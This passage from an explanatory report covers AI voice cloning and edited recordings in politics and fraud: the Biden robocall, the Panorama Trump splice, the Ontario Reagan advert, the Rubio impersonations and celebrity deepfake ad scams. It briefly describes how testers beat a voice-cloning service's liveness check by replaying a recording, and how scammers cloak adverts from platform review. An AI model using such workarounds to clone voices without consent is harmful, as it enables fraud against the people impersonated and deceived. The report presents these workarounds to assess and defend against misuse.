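Kramer said after the civil judgment that he would not pay the three voters. He told a reporter that he had ignored the suit because a jury had already acquitted him on 22 counts. He has also refused to pay the FCC. No payment has been reported since.

The FCC's fine has little force by itself. On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled eight to one against several mobile phone companies that had argued such fines violated their right to a jury trial. The court reasoned that an FCC fine binds nobody until the Justice Department sues and wins. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that a person who doesn't pay is charged no interest and faces no penalty for waiting. If the Justice Department sues, the defendant can have a new trial before a jury, which owes no deference to the FCC's findings. The government has five years from the date of the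 order to sue, which in Kramer's case means until late September 2029.

The regulator therefore had only limited success. To collect the $6 million, the government would have to try Kramer before a second jury, although the standard of proof would be lower than in his criminal trial.

### AI voices under robocall law

In its broadest response to the call, the FCC ruled unanimously on 8 February 2024, 18 days later, that the Telephone Consumer Protection Act's restrictions on calls using "an artificial or prerecorded voice" apply to voices generated by AI. Callers therefore need consent before using such a voice in a call to a mobile phone. The ruling also made it easier for state attorneys general to sue over such calls.

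The ruling allows a caller who has consent to use a cloned voice in a robocall, although it is sometimes described as a ban. It added little for calls like Kramer's, because the law already covered prerecorded messages, however they were made. It matters more for AI systems that hold a live conversation, because they play no recording.

The consent rule does not cover political calls to home landlines. The FCC exempted noncommercial recorded calls to landlines in 1992, and they are legal if the caller meets conditions such as a limit of three calls in 30 days. On 31 August 2026 the Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, asked the FCC to extend the same treatment to political calls to mobile phones, including calls with AI-generated voices. The group argues that political speech deserves at least as much freedom as the FCC already allows calls about parcel deliveries. The Dispute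 Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) listed the request as still pending on 20 October, two weeks before the midterm elections.

Granting the request would remove the simplest objection to a call like Kramer's, that the recipient never agreed to it. What Kramer did would still be illegal, because spoofing with intent to deceive and voter intimidation would both remain offences. *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (Swenson, 2026) quotes Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, as saying that a change so close to an election would create "a huge opportunity for abuse".

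### Stopping a clone at its source

All these measures came after voters had heard the message. A cloning company could in principle have refused to make it, and there are three kinds of check that companies can use to catch such requests.

The weakest safeguard is a declaration by users that they have the right to clone a voice, which would not have stopped Carpenter. In March 2025 Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, published a test in which its staff tried to clone a colleague's voice from existing recordings on six services. According to IT Brew (2025), ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo asked them only to tick a box, or make a similar statement, confirming that they had the right to use the voice. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concluded that these four companies had failed to take basic steps against unauthorised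 cloning.

A stronger check requires proof that the speaker is present. Resemble AI required users to record the voice live instead of uploading a file, but the testers defeated this by playing a recording from a computer. Descript required a recording of a specific consent statement, which NBC Miami described as difficult to fake except with a clone from another service. No public recording of a politician is likely to contain that statement, but someone could clone the politician's voice on a service with weaker checks and use the clone to produce it.

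The remaining option is to refuse to clone certain voices. In 2024 ElevenLabs announced such a safeguard, called "no-go voices", for candidates in presidential and prime-ministerial elections, beginning with the United States and Britain. One way to build such a block is to compare the speaker embedding of an uploaded sample with those of protected people and reject close matches. A block that worked would have stopped Carpenter from using ElevenLabs to clone Biden. But it protects only the people on the list, which will leave out most mayors, judges and candidates for lesser offices. The company also has to decide how close a match must be, since a loose setting will reject ordinary customers who sound like a protected person.

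None of these checks applies to software that people run themselves. With a downloaded model such as Qwen3-TTS, a user can clone a voice without any company seeing the request or keeping a record of it. Commercial safeguards still have some value against people like Carpenter, who needed a result within hours and used a convenient website. Commercial services also have account records that investigators can ask for.

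The companies that deliver a message can check it regardless of which software produced the voice. Voice Broadcasting had Kramer's recording for a day before the calls went out, and added a sentence to the end. Kramer said the company did not know what he was doing. If it had asked him for proof that Biden had approved the message, he could not have provided any.

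## Real words cut and rejoined: the Panorama edit of Trump and the Ontario advert with Reagan

In the autumn of 2025, two edited recordings of American presidents caused international disputes. The BBC had joined passages from a speech by Donald Trump, and the Canadian province of Ontario had rearranged a radio address by Ronald Reagan. Both edits used only words the presidents had spoken, without any voice cloning.

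### Twelve seconds from a 70-minute speech

On 28 October 2024, eight days before the US presidential election, the BBC's current affairs programme *Panorama* broadcast an hour-long documentary called "Trump: A Second Chance?". About 34 minutes in, it showed 12 seconds of the speech Trump gave in Washington on 6 January 2021, shortly before a crowd of his supporters attacked the Capitol. The table compares the broadcast with the speech, using the wording and times in Trump's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025).

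| Order in the broadcast | Words broadcast | Place in the speech | Context in the speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "We're going to walk down to the Capitol" | In a passage starting at 14:52 | Trump continues "and we're going to cheer on our brave senators" |
| 2 | "and I'll be there with you" | In the same passage, before the words above | Trump has just called on Congress to confront an "assault on our democracy" |
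| 3 | "And we fight. We fight like hell", and a warning that otherwise "you're not going to have a country anymore" | 69:30 | Trump is recalling his suspicion that something was wrong with the election result |

The two passages began 54 minutes and 38 seconds apart. The edit spliced them together and also reversed the order of the first two clips. The reversal made little difference, since both clips came from the same few sentences about walking to the Capitol.

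The join before "And we fight" changed much more. In the speech, Trump told his supporters to walk to the Capitol and cheer for some of the politicians there, but in the broadcast he seemed to tell them to walk there and fight. People had argued since 2021 about whether "fight like hell" was a figure of speech or an instruction, and The Spectator World's *Revealed* (2025) objected that the edit pushed viewers towards taking it as an instruction.

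The programme also left out a sentence in which Trump said the crowd would march to the Capitol "to peacefully and patriotically make your voices heard". In *Trump Wins Major Ruling in Defamation Lawsuit Against BBC* (2026), the law professor Jonathan Turley places this sentence less than a minute after "fight like hell", which suggests that Trump softened the call to fight immediately after making it. But the times in the complaint put the sentence at 15:48, almost 54 minutes before that call.

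The end of the speech gives the BBC some support. In the last minute or so, after "fight like hell", Trump again told the crowd they were going to walk down Pennsylvania Avenue to the Capitol. An uncut clip of the ending would have contained both remarks, though in the opposite order from the edit and several sentences apart. *Panorama* could have shown that clip and let viewers decide how the two were connected.

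### The memo, the resignations and the apology

Michael Prescott, a journalist, advised the BBC's editorial standards committee until June 2025. When he raised concerns about the programme, the committee asked its senior editorial adviser, David Grossman, to review it. Grossman found the splice. Prescott then described the case in a memo to the BBC's board and asked why anyone should trust the BBC if its journalists could make people "say" things they never said.

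The *Telegraph* published the memo, which LBC described as a 19-page dossier, in early November 2025. On 9 November the BBC's director general, Tim Davie, and its head of news, Deborah Turness, resigned. The same day, Trump's lawyers demanded a retraction, an apology and compensation.

The BBC apologised on 13 November. It accepted that the edit had "unintentionally created the impression" of one continuous section of the speech and wrongly suggested a direct call for violent action. But it denied that Trump had grounds for a defamation claim, DW reported.

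On the day of the apology, the *Telegraph* revealed that another BBC programme, *Newsnight*, had made a similar splice in 2022, two years before *Panorama* broadcast its version. Mick Mulvaney, Trump's former acting chief of staff and a guest on the programme, recognised the edit and said on air that the line about fighting came later in the speech.

### Trump's lawsuit and the BBC's defence

Trump sued in Florida on 15 December 2025, demanding $5 billion for defamation and another $5 billion under a state law on unfair trade practices.

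As a public figure, Trump has to prove "actual malice", which in American defamation law means that the BBC knew the material was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Trump rightly argues in his complaint that nobody joins passages nearly 55 minutes apart by accident. The BBC doesn't deny that the cut was deliberate, but it denies that anyone meant to mislead viewers, which is harder to judge from the edit alone.

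In its *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss with Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026), the BBC argues that a Florida court has no authority over a programme broadcast only in Britain. It also argues that the programme did Trump no harm, since he won the election eight days later and carried Florida by 13 points. The BBC stresses that the clip lasted 12 seconds in an hour-long film, and that Trump spoke all the words in it.

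In its defence, the BBC says that more than 100 people charged over the riot told courts they had understood Trump's remarks as a call to action. Its chair, Samir Shah, had said the edit was meant to show how Trump's supporters received the speech.

These statements are evidence that the BBC did not invent the violent interpretation of the speech. They are weaker evidence of what Trump meant, because defendants facing prison had a reason to blame somebody else. They also don't justify the splice. The programme could have used its narrator or an interview with a supporter to report how supporters understood the speech. Instead, viewers heard an interpretation in Trump's own voice. The BBC's apology called the impression "mistaken", which weakens any defence that the clip conveyed the speech's message well.

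On 10 November 2026 Judge Jeffrey Kuntz dismissed the trade practices claim but let the defamation claim proceed. He rejected the BBC's description of the edit as ordinary condensing and wrote that it was "not trimming around the edges", according to Sanders (2026), in *Trump granted delay in $10 billion BBC lawsuit deposition*. He considered it plausible, given the time between the two passages, that the BBC knew or should have known that the result was untrue. Kuntz decided only that Trump had alleged enough to continue and did not rule on the merits, according to Associated Press' *Judge allows Trump defamation case against BBC to proceed* (2026).

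The trial is due to begin on 3 May 2027. Lawyers for the BBC have yet to question Trump under oath, because he withdrew from a session planned for 16 October. In early December, Kuntz wrote that Trump "will in fact be deposed" by 22 January if the lawsuit is to continue, and ordered both sides to appear on 15 December to settle a date (Reed, 2026, *Judge rebukes Trump lawyers for deposition caveat in BBC lawsuit*). A magistrate judge ruled in July that the BBC may investigate how the public understood the speech but may not retry the riot itself (Fox LA, 2026, *Judge limits BBC from relitigating Jan. 6 in Trump lawsuit*).

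### Reagan's radio address in a different order

In October 2025 the government of Ontario began showing a one-minute advert against Trump's tariffs on American television, part of a campaign budgeted at 75 million Canadian dollars. The narration was Reagan's voice, taken from a roughly five-minute radio address he gave on 25 April 1987.

Reagan had just imposed heavy duties on some Japanese products because, he said, Japan had failed to enforce an agreement on semiconductors. In the address he defended those duties as an exception, argued at length against tariffs in general, and opposed a trade bill before Congress. The advert used six passages from the address.

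| Order in the advert | Passage | Order in the address |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Imposing tariffs looks like "the patriotic thing", but works only for a short time | 3 |
| 2 | Over the long run, trade barriers "hurt every American worker and consumer" | 1 |
| 3 | High tariffs lead to retaliation and "fierce trade wars" | 4 |
| 4 | "Then the worst happens": markets collapse and millions of people lose their jobs | 5 |
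| 5 | Countries are realising that prosperity comes from "rejecting protectionist legislation" and from fair and free competition | 2 |
| 6 | "America's jobs and growth are at stake" | 6 |

The advert therefore spliced and reordered Reagan's words. It moved the second passage later and the fifth much later than he had spoken them. It also cut everything about Japan, including his statement, immediately after the sentence about workers and consumers, that the semiconductors were "a special case". His request that Congress leave presidents free to negotiate on trade was cut too.

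On 23 October the Ronald Reagan Presidential Foundation said the advert misrepresented the address and that Ontario had not asked permission to use or edit it. It said it was considering legal action and encouraged people to watch the full address on its YouTube channel. That night, Trump called the advert fake and announced that he was ending all trade negotiations with Canada.

Ontario's premier, Doug Ford, agreed to pause the campaign, but first let the advert run during baseball's World Series that weekend. On 25 October Trump announced a further 10% tariff on Canadian goods because Ontario had not withdrawn the advert at once. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, apologised privately to Trump, who acknowledged the apology but said the talks would not restart. Trump gave the advert as his reason for ending them, although his economic adviser Kevin Hassett said frustration with Canada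 had been building for some time.

Ford's office defended the advert as an unedited excerpt from an address in the public domain. The address is in the public domain, but the advert was edited. Ontario would have done better to argue that the edits left Reagan's argument intact. Reagan told listeners that he was "loath" to impose tariffs, and each passage in the advert states a general objection to them that was also general in his address. Trump's claim that Reagan loved tariffs is much harder to reconcile with the address.

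The foundation still had a reasonable complaint. The advert left out that Reagan was explaining tariffs he had imposed that month, and that he believed unfair practices could justify them. A listener might wrongly conclude that he would have opposed every tariff. The advert's last sentence also seems to refer to tariffs, whereas Reagan was warning that a bill in Congress put jobs at risk. But he called that bill another form of protectionism, so the difference is small.

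On balance, the advert represented Reagan's economic argument fairly but left out part of his trade policy. The *Panorama* edit distorted the speaker's meaning more, even though it joined only three clips compared with the advert's six, because one join created an instruction that Trump had not given in that form.

### A voice test cannot find these edits

Trump has repeatedly said that the BBC clip was made with AI. In March 2026 he told reporters, "I never said that", and added that the words were AI-generated. *BBC Did NOT Use AI To Fabricate Trump's Jan. 6, 2021, Remarks* (Payne, 2026) compares this claim with his lawsuit, which alleges that the BBC edited together unrelated parts of the speech and does not allege any use of AI. Futurism's *Words in Mouths* pointed out the same contradiction when Trump announced the suit in December. His lawyers' complaint reproduces the words from the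 speech.

Software that detects synthetic speech would correctly find none in either recording, and a comparison of speaker embeddings would correctly match the voices to Trump and Reagan. Neither result would show that anyone had moved or removed a sentence. A "not AI" headline could even make matters worse if readers took it to mean that the clip was an accurate record.

Joining clips can leave traces, such as a jump in the background noise. But the *Panorama* clips came from one speech, given at one microphone within little more than an hour, so the sound on either side of a join may be very similar. A trace would show only that somebody had made a cut, not what was missing, and fair news reports contain cuts too.

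Comparing the clip with the complete recording answers those questions directly. Somebody with a transcript can find each phrase, note when it occurs, and see whether the times increase steadily. In the BBC clip, the times go slightly backwards and then jump forward by nearly 55 minutes. Software can make the same comparison. This shows which words an editor removed or moved, though people may still disagree about whether the change matters.

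### When an edit becomes a misquotation

Journalists have to shorten speeches, and a US Supreme Court ruling on altered quotations in print offers a practical standard for judging the result. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the court held that deliberately changing a person's words counts as knowingly publishing a falsehood only if the change materially alters the meaning.

One way to apply this is to imagine playing the missing material to someone who has heard only the edited version. If that person would change their mind about what the speaker was saying, the edit is a misquotation. Removing "not" from "I do not agree" fails this test, while removing a cough, a repetition or a long example usually passes.

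The *Panorama* edit changed what Trump appeared to say. In the full speech, he talked about walking to the Capitol and cheering on members of Congress, and the line about fighting came 54 minutes later. A viewer who heard both in context could still believe that Trump wanted violence, but not that he told the crowd in one sentence to walk to the Capitol and fight. The Reagan advert mostly preserved his meaning. In the parts it left out, Reagan made exceptions, but he still held that tariffs do harm in the long run.

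Prescott's memo contains a smaller case of the same problem. He criticised *Panorama* for its edit and then gave what he said were Trump's actual words, in which the promise to walk to the Capitol is followed directly by "I know that everyone here will soon be marching". The London Economic pointed out that Prescott had shortened the quotation without marking the gap. The missing words included the lines about cheering for some politicians and "probably not" cheering so much for others.

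His version covers about a minute of speech, so it distorts far less than a join across nearly an hour, but it still makes the passage sound calmer than it was. Editors can make a speaker seem gentler as easily as more violent, and people are less likely to complain about an omission that supports their own side.

### How editors show that something is missing

Clive Coleman, the BBC's former legal affairs correspondent, criticised the programme, saying broadcast journalists learn early on never to join footage from different times in a way that makes the audience think it is one piece. This older rule is stricter than the test for misquotation, because it forbids hiding a join even when the join doesn't change the meaning. It is also easier to apply, because an editor doesn't have to decide what the speaker meant.

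In print, three dots show that a writer has left words out. Television and radio editors have several equivalents:

- **A visible cut.** The speaker's head or hands suddenly change position, so viewers can see that time has passed. Editors often hide this jump by showing the crowd or another scene while the voice continues, which also hides the evidence of the cut.
- **A flash or fade.** The picture turns white or black for a moment between two excerpts. The signal is familiar to many viewers but disappears if somebody copies only the sound.
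- **A spoken bridge.** A reporter says something like "near the end of the speech, he added" between the excerpts. This works on radio as well as television, and can also say how much time passed and whether the order has changed.

A flash between the passages would have improved the *Panorama* clip by showing that Trump had not spoken them continuously. But viewers wouldn't have known whether the gap was five seconds or 54 minutes, and they might still have assumed that the fighting was to take place at the Capitol. A line of narration giving the length of the gap would have added a few seconds and largely removed that impression.

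Cutting "not" from "I do not agree" is also still a misquotation if a white flash marks the cut, because no viewer could guess that the missing word reversed the meaning.

Adverts follow looser conventions than news programmes, and viewers probably expect them to be selective, but they have less reason to expect that someone has rearranged a president's sentences. The Ontario advert played Reagan's voice over other scenes, so no jump in his picture showed where the passages were joined. A caption giving the date of the address and describing the narration as rearranged excerpts would have made the editing clear without changing the advert's argument.

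Publishing the full recording alongside the edited one helps viewers more than any signal inside the clip. CBS's *60 Minutes* broadcast 28 minutes of its interview with Trump that same autumn and posted the video and transcript of the full 73-minute conversation online (Fortune, 2025). Most viewers will never read a transcript that long, but a journalist or an opponent who suspects a misleading cut can check the original within minutes.

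## Cloned voices used for fraud: the Rubio messages and celebrity adverts

A fraudster who clones a famous voice may send the recording to one person, who has nothing to compare it with, whereas anyone with the full speech could check the BBC's edit of Trump or Ontario's edit of Reagan. Other fraudsters put the famous person in an advert that thousands of people see, but each viewer decides alone whether to pay.

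### The false Marco Rubio on Signal

In mid-June 2025, someone pretending to be Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, used the messaging app Signal to contact three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. The impostor left voicemails for at least two of them in an AI-generated imitation of Rubio's voice, and texted one person an invitation to talk on Signal. The account's display name looked like an email address, according to Axios' *Rubio impersonation campaign underscores broad risk of AI voice scams*.

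The State Department described the messages in a 3 July cable to all its diplomatic and consular posts. The impostor probably hoped to gain "access to information or accounts", according to the cable, quoted in KSL's *Rubio impersonator using AI contacted foreign ministers, cable says*. The department saw no direct cyber threat to its own systems. It worried that information it had shared with outsiders could leak if the impostor got into their accounts, so it suggested that staff warn their outside contacts about fake accounts.

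The department hasn't released the voicemails or named the recipients, and nobody has said publicly which software made the voice. The cable named no suspect. It mentioned a separate phishing campaign from April that used a fake State Department email address. Security companies attributed that campaign to someone associated with Russia's foreign intelligence service.

People disagreed about how good the Rubio fake was. An unnamed official called the hoaxes unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated" (Lee, 2025, *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio*). Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace thought the attempt was well made and failed only because it didn't catch anyone at a vulnerable moment (Goldman, 2025, *How a deepfake of Marco Rubio exposed the alarming ease*). Goldman found no public evidence that the messages had fooled anybody. The official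 was better placed to know, but outsiders can't settle the question without the recordings.

### The Wiles calls and the FBI's warnings

A few weeks earlier, the *Wall Street Journal* had reported that somebody was impersonating Susie Wiles, President Trump's chief of staff, in texts and calls to senators, governors and business executives. Some who answered heard a voice like hers, possibly generated by AI. Wiles believed somebody had hacked the contacts in her personal phone, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cybersecurity Officials Say Wiles Impersonation Raises Red Flag* (2025). That would explain how the caller knew whom to call.

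The impostor asked one member of Congress for a list of people who might be eligible for presidential pardons, and also asked for a cash transfer. According to AlterNet's *Trump's top aide had her phone hacked*, people became suspicious because the caller asked questions about Trump that Wiles could have answered herself, used stiff and ungrammatical language, and contacted them from unfamiliar numbers. None of these clues involved the sound of the voice, and a better-prepared impostor could avoid most of them.

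FBI officials told the White House they didn't believe a foreign nation was involved, according to a *Journal* passage quoted in Legal Insurrection's *FBI Investigating Scheme to Impersonate Trump's Chief of Staff* (2025).

In May 2025 the FBI warned the public that people had been posing as senior US officials since April, using text messages and AI-generated voice messages. Many of the targets were current or former officials themselves. In December the bureau moved the start of this activity back to 2023 and said that the targets included officials' relatives and friends. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) sets out how a typical approach develops:

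1. The target receives a text message from a supposed official about a subject the target knows well.
2. Almost at once, the impostor asks to continue on an encrypted app such as Signal, Telegram or WhatsApp.
3. The impostor builds trust there, perhaps by discussing trade policy, offering a meeting with the president or mentioning a seat on a company's board.
4. The requests begin. They may be for a copy of a passport, a transfer to a foreign bank, an introduction to somebody else, or a code that gives the impostor the target's contact list.

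A stolen contact list gives the impostors their next targets and the names of people those targets trust. The cloned voice is therefore a small part of the fraud, useful mainly for overcoming the target's first doubts. CyberScoop noted that the bureau didn't specify how many people the impostors had approached.

### Arrests and attributions in 2026

Neither the Rubio case nor the Wiles case has led to a publicly reported arrest. The main campaign that US agencies attributed to a culprit in 2026 used a related method that needs no cloned voice. In March the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, announced that Russian intelligence services had got into thousands of individual messaging accounts, mainly by posing as the app's support staff and asking for security codes (FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts* (2026)). In June they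 identified some of the attackers as officers of the FSB, Russia's security service (FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications* (2026)).

A Mexican case is much closer to the Rubio messages. In October 2026 the authorities announced that police had detained Luis Miranda Contreras, a former treasurer of the state of Michoacán, with his wife, two of his children and a bodyguard. Investigators allege that the group used AI tools to impersonate Supreme Court justices, governors, mayors and officials of the presidency in phone calls to obtain money and public contracts.

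Miranda's earlier record had put him on a warning list in the banking system, so the group usually asked for cash, according to Aristegui Noticias' *Cómo un exfuncionario estatal de Michoacán montó con IA una sofisticada red* (2026). When it needed a bank transfer, it allegedly used his daughter's architecture and construction company. The authorities date the scheme to at least 2021, though they haven't said that it used AI from the start. The Mexican authorities say the group impersonated the judges and governors, but some international coverage, including Jamaica Observer's *Mexico busts extortion network that used AI to clone VIP voices* (2026), described them as the targets of the extortion.

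The same trick can bring in large sums when the target can authorise payments. In a US indictment in November, prosecutors accused three men of imitating company executives, sometimes by voice, to take about $129 million from businesses between 2024 and 2026 (Greig (2026), in *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI*). The men are awaiting extradition from Europe.

### Why nobody corrects a private message

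When a fake clip of a politician spreads in public, the politician can deny it, journalists can compare it with other recordings, and platforms can label it. These responses require someone other than the intended victim to hear the clip. A Signal voicemail goes to one person, and Signal can't check it for fakes because messages are encrypted. The recipient may also keep quiet, since a foreign minister who had exchanged messages with a Rubio impersonator would probably not want to announce it.

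Corrections therefore arrive late. The State Department sent its cable more than two weeks after the messages, and the public learned of the messages five days later, on 8 July. An impostor who had obtained a security code in June would have had plenty of time to use it.

Even a prompt public warning would have been of only limited help to the next target. A governor who saw it would have known that somebody was cloning Rubio's voice, but not whether the voicemail on her own phone was fake.

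### Why calling back works

The FBI's main advice in both of its warnings is to find a phone number for the supposed caller independently and ring it. If the governor hears a message in Rubio's voice asking for a security code, for example, she can call the State Department on a number from her own records and ask his office whether he left the message. The check works as well against good clones as bad ones, because even an impostor with a perfect clone doesn't control the department's phone line.

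Asking the caller questions is a much weaker check because live voice conversion lets an impostor answer them in the cloned voice. The FBI also suggests listening closely to tone and word choice, but warns that a clone can sound nearly identical to the real person.

The number used to call back and check a message has to come from somewhere other than the message, since an impostor can supply his own. A familiar number on the screen doesn't prove who is calling, because callers can spoof it. But dialling that number still reaches its real owner, as it did after Steve Kramer's robocall.

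Calling back fails if the attacker controls the channel used to check. Someone who has taken over an official's real Signal account can reply to messages sent there and confirm the lie. For this reason, the FBI and CISA recommend contacting the sender through a different channel. After a suspicious Signal message, for example, the target can phone the official's office.

Messages from senior officials are also harder to check, since few people can ring a secretary of state and expect an answer. But an aide can confirm whether the secretary sent a message. Fraudsters prefer targets who feel they can't wait, though most genuine requests can wait for that confirmation.

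### From a celebrity advert to a payment

Impostors can use private messages to target a few carefully chosen people, or adverts to reach a large audience in the hope that a small share will pay. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses the term "celeb-bait" for adverts that misuse a famous person's image to lead people to a scam website.

On 26 February 2026 Meta sued several advertisers. Meta (2026) accuses two people in Brazil of using altered images and voices of celebrities to promote fraudulent healthcare products. It accuses another Brazilian group of using deepfakes of a prominent doctor to advertise health products that lacked regulatory approval, and of selling courses teaching others to do the same. A third suit accuses a company in Shenzhen, China, of using celebrity adverts to draw people in the United States, Japan and elsewhere into fake investment groups.

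In such a scheme, the scammer first pays the platform, which checks the advert and the page it links to before showing the advert to users. Some scammers get past this check by "cloaking", or sending the platform's review system to a harmless page and real users to a different one. Meta's cloaking suit was against a Vietnamese advertiser who misused a handbag brand, but the method would work just as well with a celebrity. On the scam page, the user gives card details, buys a worthless product or joins a chat group where somebody recommends an investment.

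Small payments to scammers can add up. Brazilian police began an investigation in August 2024 after a victim reported an Instagram advert in which an altered video of the model Gisele Bündchen promoted a skincare product. Another advert used her likeness to offer free suitcases, and people paid the shipping fee (Tech Digest). Police arrested four suspects in October 2025. By then the country's anti-money-laundering agency had identified more than 20 million reais ($3.9 million) in suspicious funds, according to The Star's *Brazilian scammers, raking in millions, used Gisele Bundchen deepfakes on Instagram ads* (2025). The police called the videos deepfakes, but it is unclear from the reports whether the scammers also cloned her voice.

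Many victims lost so little that they never complained, which investigators called "statistical immunity" (AI Incident Database's *Incident 1224*). If the average payment was 50 reais, for example, 20 million reais would be 400,000 payments. Few people would go to the police over 50 reais, and a single complaint wouldn't look like part of a multimillion-dollar fraud.

Scammers use investment adverts to seek much larger sums from each victim. In 2025 the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project and its partners used leaked records to describe a call centre in Tbilisi, Georgia, that had taken about $35 million from more than 6,000 people. Some had first seen a deepfake of a celebrity such as the British money expert Martin Lewis. The advert only collected names and phone numbers, and sales staff then rang each person and persuaded them to make repeated deposits. Georgian prosecutors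 have since said that the outcome of their case depends largely on material from abroad (JAMnews' *Georgian scam call centres*).

Meta says one of its programmes protects the images of more than 500,000 celebrities and public figures. An image-matching system would miss an advert that played a cloned voice over unrelated pictures. Meta also earns money from scam adverts until it removes them. According to PPC Land, Meta estimated in internal documents reviewed by Reuters that about 10% of its revenue came from adverts for scams and banned goods, and that users saw 15 billion higher-risk scam adverts a day.

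Drauzio Varella, the doctor in the Brazilian deepfakes, called Meta's lawsuits "a drop in the ocean" and its platforms "partners in the fraud" (Arab News' *Meta sues Brazil, China advertisers over celebrity deepfake scams*). Brazil's Supreme Court had already ruled in June 2025 that platforms can be liable for criminal adverts if they don't act quickly (The Sun).

### How much people lose

The best official figures come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts public complaints about internet crime. The most widely quoted private estimate is from Surfshark, which sells privacy software. Goldman reported that estimate in July 2025.

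| Losses | Who counted | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| $893 million | FBI | All 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI |
| $632 million | FBI | Investment scams among those complaints |
| $7.1 million | FBI | Impersonation of government officials among those complaints |
| $897 million | Surfshark | All deepfake fraud up to mid-2025 |
| $401 million | Surfshark | Fake investments promoted with the likeness of a public figure |

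The two totals are close only by coincidence, since they cover different periods and different kinds of fraud. The FBI's figure includes scams in which AI only wrote the messages, so it overstates the losses from cloned voices and faces. But it also leaves out losses that victims never reported or didn't realise involved AI. The FBI counted $8.6 billion in losses to investment scams in 2025, and only about 7% of that came from complaints that mentioned AI.

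The average loss reported in the 4,356 complaints about AI-related investment scams was about $145,000. People aged 60 and over made 14% of all AI-related complaints but suffered 39% of the losses. The report has no comparable AI figures for earlier years, so it can't show how quickly the problem is growing. Surfshark reported 150 deepfake incidents in 2024 and 580 in the first half of 2025, though some of that rise may reflect greater press attention.

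The $7.1 million in reported losses from government impersonation is a poor measure of cases like Rubio's, because an impersonator who wants a minister's contact list or information about a negotiation causes no loss that a victim would enter on the form.

### What a celebrity can do in law

Many American states recognise a "right of publicity", which lets people control the commercial use of their identity. It covered imitated voices long before AI. In the 1980s the singer Bette Midler turned down a Ford advert, and Ford's agency hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. A federal appeals court held in 1988 that deliberately imitating a well-known singer's distinctive voice to sell a product was unlawful in California, and a jury later awarded her $400,000. A celebrity whose cloned voice is used to sell skincare has much the same claim, but she has to find the seller to pursue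 it.

Newer laws and proposals try to widen this protection in several ways:

- **Tennessee's ELVIS Act**, in force since July 2024, protects a person's voice whether a recording contains the real voice or a simulation. It also allows lawsuits against anyone who supplies software whose primary purpose is to produce a person's voice or likeness without permission. A general cloning model has many lawful uses, so its makers could argue that this part doesn't apply to them.
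- **The proposed NO FAKES Act**, which a group of US senators reintroduced in April 2025, would create a nationwide right over digital replicas of a person's voice and appearance. Platforms would have to remove an unauthorised replica after receiving a notice.
- **Denmark's likeness proposal**, which the government announced in 2025, would use copyright law to give everyone, famous or not, a right to stop others from sharing realistic digital imitations of their appearance or voice. Protection would last for 50 years after death.

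Two professional voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, have tested the older laws in court. They recorded scripts for anonymous clients on a freelancing website and later found the company Lovo selling clones of their voices under other names. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York let them pursue claims for breach of contract and under the state's publicity and consumer protection laws. He dismissed their trademark claims and most of their copyright claims. Copyright in a sound recording does not cover new speech that only sounds like it. The ruling did not decide whether Lovo was liable.

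In August 2025, a German court ordered a YouTuber to pay €4,000 to Manfred Lehmann, the German dubbing voice of Bruce Willis, for using an AI imitation of Lehmann's voice in two videos. The court based the sum on what a licence would have cost. That is a sensible way to compensate an actor for lost work, but €4,000 would do little to deter a fraud ring that takes in millions.

The bigger obstacle is finding somebody to sue, because scam advertisers hide behind false names and foreign companies. Celebrities have therefore sued the platforms. Section 230, a US law that shields websites from liability for what users post, has an exception for intellectual property, but federal appeals courts disagree about whether that exception covers state publicity rights. The Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest sued Meta over fake investment adverts that used his likeness. In June 2024 a judge in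 California refused to dismiss the case under Section 230, partly because Meta's own advertising tools may have helped to shape the adverts.

These rights would give Rubio little help. The right of publicity concerns commercial use, and Tennessee's law covers making a voice available to the public, but the impostor left private voicemails. Federal law already makes it a crime to pose as a US official to obtain something of value, but prosecutors have lacked a suspect.

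### The free-expression objections

Few people think scammers should be free to make a doctor appear to recommend a fake medicine. Objections begin when a legal right over one's voice also restricts speech that isn't selling anything. Christopher Kohls's parody of Kamala Harris, for example, cloned her voice without her permission, as any effective parody of this kind would. Tennessee's law, the NO FAKES bill and the Danish proposal all allow some satire or parody, and the two American texts also protect news reporting and commentary.

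A legal exception may not help much in practice, because platforms have to decide quickly whether a disputed clip qualifies. Under the NO FAKES bill, a platform risks damages if it wrongly leaves a replica online, but usually risks little more than a user's annoyance if it wrongly removes a parody. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has argued that the bill would lead platforms to install filters that take down lawful speech. Software can match a voice to a protected person, but the match wouldn't distinguish a parody or a news report about a scam from the scam itself.

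Supporters of the bill reply that a false advert does most of its harm within days, long before a court could rule. This is a strong argument for removing adverts quickly, because the platform can demand the advertiser's identity and check the product. The argument is weaker for political videos, because the notice may come from a politician who dislikes being mocked.

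## Supposed leaked recordings on social media: Slovakia 2023 and Los Angeles 2026

A faked leak can reach as many people as a celebrity advert, but because it supposedly records a private conversation, listeners have no public version to compare it with. In September 2023, one such clip circulated in Slovakia two days before a national election, and fact-checkers concluded that it was fake. In December 2026, a supposedly leaked recording of Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles, spread online. Bass says it is fake, but early reports contain little evidence either way.

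### A conversation about buying votes

The Slovak clip, a video lasting 2 minutes 13 seconds, showed still photographs of Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, and Monika Tódová, an investigative journalist at the newspaper *Denník N*. Voices resembling theirs discussed buying votes in Roma settlements and paying Tódová in a way that nobody could call a bribe.

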